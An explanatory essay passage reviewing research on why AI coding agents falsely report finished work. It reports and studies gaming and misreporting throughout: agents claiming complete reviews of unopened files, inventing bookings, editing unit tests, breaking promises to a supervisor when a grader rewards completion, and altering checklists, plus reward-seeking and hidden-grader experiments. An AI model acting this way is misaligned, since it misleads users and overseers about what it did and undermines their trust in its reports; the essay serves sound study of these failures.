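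Jiang and colleagues call this sycophancy, but obedience explains it about as well. The simulated user explicitly asked for more changes every time, and the team describes it as deliberately demanding and "semi-adversarial". When agents did stop, they usually refused outright and often asked for a concrete goal, as a careful colleague might. The study also did not vary how the models were trained, so it cannot connect the behaviour to human ratings.

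The refactoring agents did too much work, while the agents that skipped files in OverclaimBench did too little. Sycophancy could explain both, since a user who requests refactoring can see the edits, and a user who requests a long review sees mostly the report. But an explanation that fits opposite behaviors needs more specific evidence, such as a comparison of agents that differ only in whether their training rewarded users' approval.

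### When the user finds out

False reports can also lower users' approval of an agent. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of the work behind it. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a claim about the work that was false or went beyond the evidence. One hundred reports contained two or more.

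Unfaithful claims are a broader category than overclaiming because they include claims that the agent's record does not contradict. An agent that changes some code and announces without evidence that the bug is fixed has made an unfaithful claim, but it may be mistaken. The 37.24% figure is therefore not a rate of overclaiming, let alone of deliberate deception.

To study what happens after a false report, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure they existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction meant to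 create a table. In another case, an agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its changes to the wrong repository.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Further user turns per problem | 4.29 on average, median 3 |
| Recorded agent working time per problem | 12.71 minutes on average, median 5.57 |
| Messages expressing dissatisfaction in these cases | 40.28% of 849 |
| Messages expressing dissatisfaction in other sessions | 17.90% of 849 |

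Users who catch a false claim are clearly less happy than users in general, which gives product makers a commercial reason to want honest reports. It is less clear how much of the unhappiness comes from the false claim itself. If an agent had admitted that its fix didn't work, the user would still have had a broken database and might still have complained. Some of the extra turns also went into work the agent would have had to finish anyway. Yang and colleagues compared the cases with a random sample of messages from other sessions, but a better comparison would be with sessions in which an agent failed at a similar task and admitted it.

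For training, what matters is whether the displeasure reaches the reward. Suppose users give an honest admission of failure an average rating of a, a false claim of success u if they haven't discovered the truth, and d if they have. If a share q of ratings come after discovery, the false claim earns (1 − q)u + qd on average. With u above a and a above d, it beats the admission whenever

q < (u − a)/(u − d)

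If, for example, users rated an undiscovered false claim 9, an honest admission 5 and a discovered false claim 2, training would favour the false claim unless q, the share of ratings given after discovery, was at least 4/7, or about 57%. If users rated the admission 7, that threshold would fall to 29%. A product maker could encourage honesty either by collecting ratings later or by getting users to value a clear admission more. In the booking experiment no user discovered the failure, so q was zero and any rating advantage over an admission was enough for training to favour the false claim.

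The same user's ratings can thus reward opposite behaviors, depending on when the user gives them. A developer who reads "all tests pass" and immediately clicks thumbs up rewards the claim, whether or not it is true. If the developer runs the tests first, the rating depends on the results. If the developer clicks thumbs up immediately and discovers a week later that the claim was false, the rating will stand unless the product's maker traces the developer's complaint back to the original report.

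A prompt complaint can also count against the wrong message. In the cases that Yang and colleagues studied, 30.71% of users' messages, not counting the first challenge to each claim, still expressed dissatisfaction. By then the agent might be admitting the error or repairing the damage. A system that scored each reply by the tone of the user's next message would penalise some of these corrections as well as the original false report.

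Users, like paid raters, can run a program more easily than they can find out which files an agent read, so some false claims may never lead to a complaint. Cases that begin with a user's challenge therefore probably underrepresent false claims of a thorough review, the kind OverclaimBench measures.

An earlier study of developer sessions by Tang and colleagues, from which Yang and colleagues drew their cases, found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised. The share could have grown because other problems became rarer, or because developers became better at spotting inaccurate reports, which the study counted only when a developer objected. The growth therefore does not by itself show that users' displeasure has been too weak to stop false reports.

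Product makers can check an agent's report before the user responds to it. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares a report with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample of ordinary reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. A maker could use such a detector to withhold reward from a false report even if the user liked it. However, the booking experiment suggests a risk, because when screening removed false claims of success, the agent found another way to avoid disclosing the failure. A detector would therefore have to look for what a report leaves out as well as check what it claims.

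## Automated grading and other explanations

Developers train coding agents with rewards from software tests and language-model graders as well as from human ratings. If the automated rewards alone can lead agents to overclaim, human raters' preference for confident reports may contribute little to the false reports that agents write today.

### How tests and model graders could reward a false report

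A software test checks the agent's code and not its report, so a false claim of success cannot make the test pass. Tests could still reinforce such claims indirectly. Developers often score a whole run once, at the end, and training then makes everything the agent wrote in a high-scoring run more likely, including its last message.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes the tests on 80 and truthfully reports success each time. It fails the other 20, admitting failure in 10 cases and claiming success in 10. So 80 of the 90 reports of success come with a passing score, and none of the 10 admissions of failure do. A failed run scores the same whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, so a model that learned when each kind of report is true would gain nothing by overclaiming. But a model that learned only that passing runs end with a report of success would overclaim whenever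 it failed.

A model grader that reads an agent's report can reward the claim of success directly. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite SALMON, a training method whose assistant began adding that its own answers were helpful or perfect. But graders differ in how easily this fools them. In one test with a version of GPT-4 as the grader, fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. As with human raters, the share of false claims that the grader catches matters, and a model grader has the advantage that it can easily read the whole log.

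In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or "'trick' fallible graders", because successful attempts earn a high reward. It gave the example of o3, an earlier reasoning model, which sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI did not say whether the fallible graders were people, reward models, other language models or tests. It also said that some deception may come from deceptive text in the data a model first learns from.

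Smyth and colleagues cite this passage as OpenAI attributing o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. That is a fair reading, though OpenAI only describes a general mechanism and gives o3 as an example. It reports no experiment that traced o3's claims to a particular reward. The passage therefore supports the idea that bad grading teaches models to overclaim, but it doesn't help identify who or what did the grading.

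### Models that follow the grader

A model might also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them even when users or developers want something else. This is called reward-seeking, and it is more general than a habit of claiming success. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They worked with checkpoints, copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment had four steps:

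1. The team generated two sets of fictional documents. In one, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then must either keep its word or break it to finish the job.
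4. They counted how often each copy broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

Each set of documents had to describe leadership as well as the grader. A model that learned only what the grader rewarded might have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing, and a model trying to do what its developers wanted would then have looked like one seeking reward.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward completion | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Gap, points |
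|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it was given any documents. The documents describing a grader that rewarded completion had therefore changed little, while those describing a grader that rewarded honesty had a large effect. This suggests that the late checkpoint already behaved as if completion was rewarded. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because both made honesty more salient. The gaps between the two sets are therefore a better guide than the individual percentages.

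A second test, in which the agent was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. To check whether the late checkpoint had simply absorbed documents better, Højmark and colleagues also taught the checkpoints that different authorities preferred different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, leadership and EU law. When the documents described a conflict between any two of the other three, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

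The clearest evidence that this can happen without human ratings comes from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored only by unit tests. These models had learned to edit the tests. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model or on how the training went.

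None of this research measured false claims of finished work. Breaking a promise is a different kind of dishonesty, though in one published example the agent also hid what it had done. The o3 results come from one training run and unreleased checkpoints, and later safety training may have changed the behaviour. The grader in the documents was automated, but the definition of reward-seeking covers any grader, including a reward model trained on people's choices. A reward-seeking model could therefore overclaim to get a higher score from human raters as readily as from a model judge.

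### Work that is hard to check

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in everyday use, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job while it works on another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model's report described the leftover code as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

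Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking. He thinks most of it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training rather than from a single deliberate aim, and he mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. His observations fit that explanation, since the problems were worst on large tasks that a program could not easily score. This makes graders who judge by appearance a more likely cause than software tests. But those graders may be people or models, and Greenblatt describes the reports as if they were optimised to fool "grader AIs or humans".

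He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can work from. Training might have penalised long runs, or cut them off and counted them as failures. Either would have taught the agent to stop early, regardless of what kind of report people preferred, but would not explain why it then failed to mention the missing work.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports a related pattern from training such agents: an agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones, pass them and declare the task done. Both accounts are personal, and Greenblatt says that his unusually hard, long-running tasks probably make the problem more common. The accounts usefully describe the behaviour, but neither author reports a controlled test of its cause.

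Greenblatt expects companies to fix the failures that customers notice. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He is more doubtful that commercial pressure will fix the subtler cases, where even experts disagree about whether the work is good. OverclaimBench, which tested models released after he wrote, shows that the behaviour was still common in mid-2026, at least on long reviews.

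### Lessons that fail to carry over, and honest mistakes

Overclaiming could arise even if every grader in training was accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns an aim that produces the intended behaviour throughout training but different behaviour later. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to report completion in the same way. If the tasks in training were easy enough that an agent always did the work it reported, its rewards would have been the same whether it aimed to do the work or only to say it was done. The difference would appear only when a user assigned something long and tedious.

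An agent may also report success because it has not detected its own errors. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run a fictional company through Odoo, a business program that handles sales, stock and staff. Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the easiest tasks, such as issuing invoices. On harder tasks, both models broke rules or chose poor plans, yet they almost always reported success. One agent, told to order only from American suppliers, picked companies with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database listed each supplier's country.

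Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the uneven feedback Odoo gives an agent. A misspelled field name produces an error at once, but a breach of company policy produces none, so code that runs looks like a finished task. They also describe the behavior as a form of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of success but not the purpose behind it, so it is not purely an innocent mistake. They suggest that coding agents learned in training to treat code that runs as success.

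The same confusion appears in real developer sessions. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims, and in 56 of them the agent took a genuine edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next try.

These explanations can all be true of different reports, or even of the same one. They do make different predictions:

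| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | Overclaiming falls if human raters see the full record during training, with all other rewards unchanged |
| Automated grading | Overclaiming develops in a model whose training never used human ratings |
| Reward-seeking | Changing only the model's beliefs about its grader changes how often it overclaims |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Overclaiming appears on tasks more laborious than those in training, even if every grader was accurate |
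| Sincere error | The agent repeats the claim when asked directly, and corrects it only after seeing new evidence |

Sincere error is hardest to reconcile with the evidence on skipped work. Greenblatt found that a model that had left part of a task undone would typically say so as soon as he asked. An agent that opened one file and reported reading 240 had evidence in its own context that the report was false. Still, a direct question may lead a model to check something it had lost track of, so a quick admission doesn't prove that it knew the truth when it wrote the report. Sincere error remains a good explanation for false claims that a fix works, because the agent's record may contain no evidence against them.

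Goal misgeneralisation and bad grading are harder to tell apart. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. Goal misgeneralisation predicts this, but bad grading predicts much the same, because an agent can earn its reward on an easy job by doing the work.

### Whether overclaiming is sycophancy

Falsely reporting that a task is done counts as sycophancy in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Whether overclaiming and flattery share a cause matters more than what we call them. If they do, training a model to flatter should make its work reports less honest, and training it not to flatter should make them more honest.

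There is some evidence that training a model to be sycophantic can lead it to overstate task success. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with political sycophancy. Models trained on the early tasks sometimes later altered a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. However, the researchers rewarded sycophancy on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary human ratings would have the same effect. In the booking experiment, an agent learned to invent bookings while its scores on two standard sycophancy tests stayed the same, which suggests that false reports can also develop separately from sycophancy.

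OpenAI trained GPT-5 separately against sycophancy and false reports. It used an automated score to penalise sycophantic replies, and rewarded honest admissions of failure in a different set of tasks. Sycophancy and false reports were both less common than in earlier models, but because GPT-5 received both kinds of training, it is unclear whether training against one problem also reduced the other.

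Training on human feedback may also matter because it can fail to remove overclaiming that has another cause. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved much more widely. Standard RLHF safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests where the model acted as an agent. If overclaiming follows the same pattern, automated grading could cause it, and human feedback could hide the problem by removing it from conversation but not from agents' work.

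### Training models to admit failure

If poor rewards cause false reports, better rewards should reduce them. For GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware, some tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to an image that was missing. OpenAI compared the resulting reasoning model with o3:

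| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on obstructed coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Responses flagged as deceptive in representative ChatGPT conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The last row comes from an automated monitor that read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimated that about 81% of its flags were correct and that it caught about 84% of deceptive responses. The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so large improvements on them were expected. The smaller improvement in ordinary conversations is better evidence that the training carried over. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only this training.

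A later experiment better isolates the role of reward. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 answered the user and then wrote a confession reporting whether it had followed its instructions. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. Most of these failures came from confusion, so some false reports are sincere.

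OpenAI then used a weak model to grade both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this grader in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate. The same grader thus led to deceptive answers and honest confessions, depending on whether admitting a fault reduced the model's reward. Neither the deception nor the honesty required a human rater. OpenAI ran the work on a small scale and calls it a proof of concept, but it is good evidence that incentives matter.

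The results for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released almost a year after GPT-5, look discouraging by comparison. In OverclaimBench, its three versions left files untouched in 219 of 300 runs and disclosed this in only 14. Their reports were misleading in the other 205 incomplete runs (93.6%), and in 48.4% of all incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review.

Training models to admit failure may still have lowered the rate. OverclaimBench cannot rule this out, because it did not include o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without such training. The test also required a different kind of honesty. GPT-5 learned to admit that something had stopped it, but nothing stopped the agents in OverclaimBench from opening the remaining files. To report honestly, they had to admit that they had chosen not to open them. A model could learn to make the first kind of admission without the second, particularly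 if it had learned which admissions its grader rewards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested it by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI did not correct this result for the number of behaviours it compared, and it still listed overclaiming success among the common, mostly minor faults of its coding agents.

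OpenAI also examined cases of dishonesty, involving broken tools or impossible coding tasks, that a monitor reading only the model's reasoning had missed. In some, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to disclose the problem, but its final message presented unverified work as complete. OpenAI selected these cases because the monitor had missed them, so they may be unusual. They fit poorly with a deliberate plan to fool a grader and better with a learned habit of ending with a report of success.
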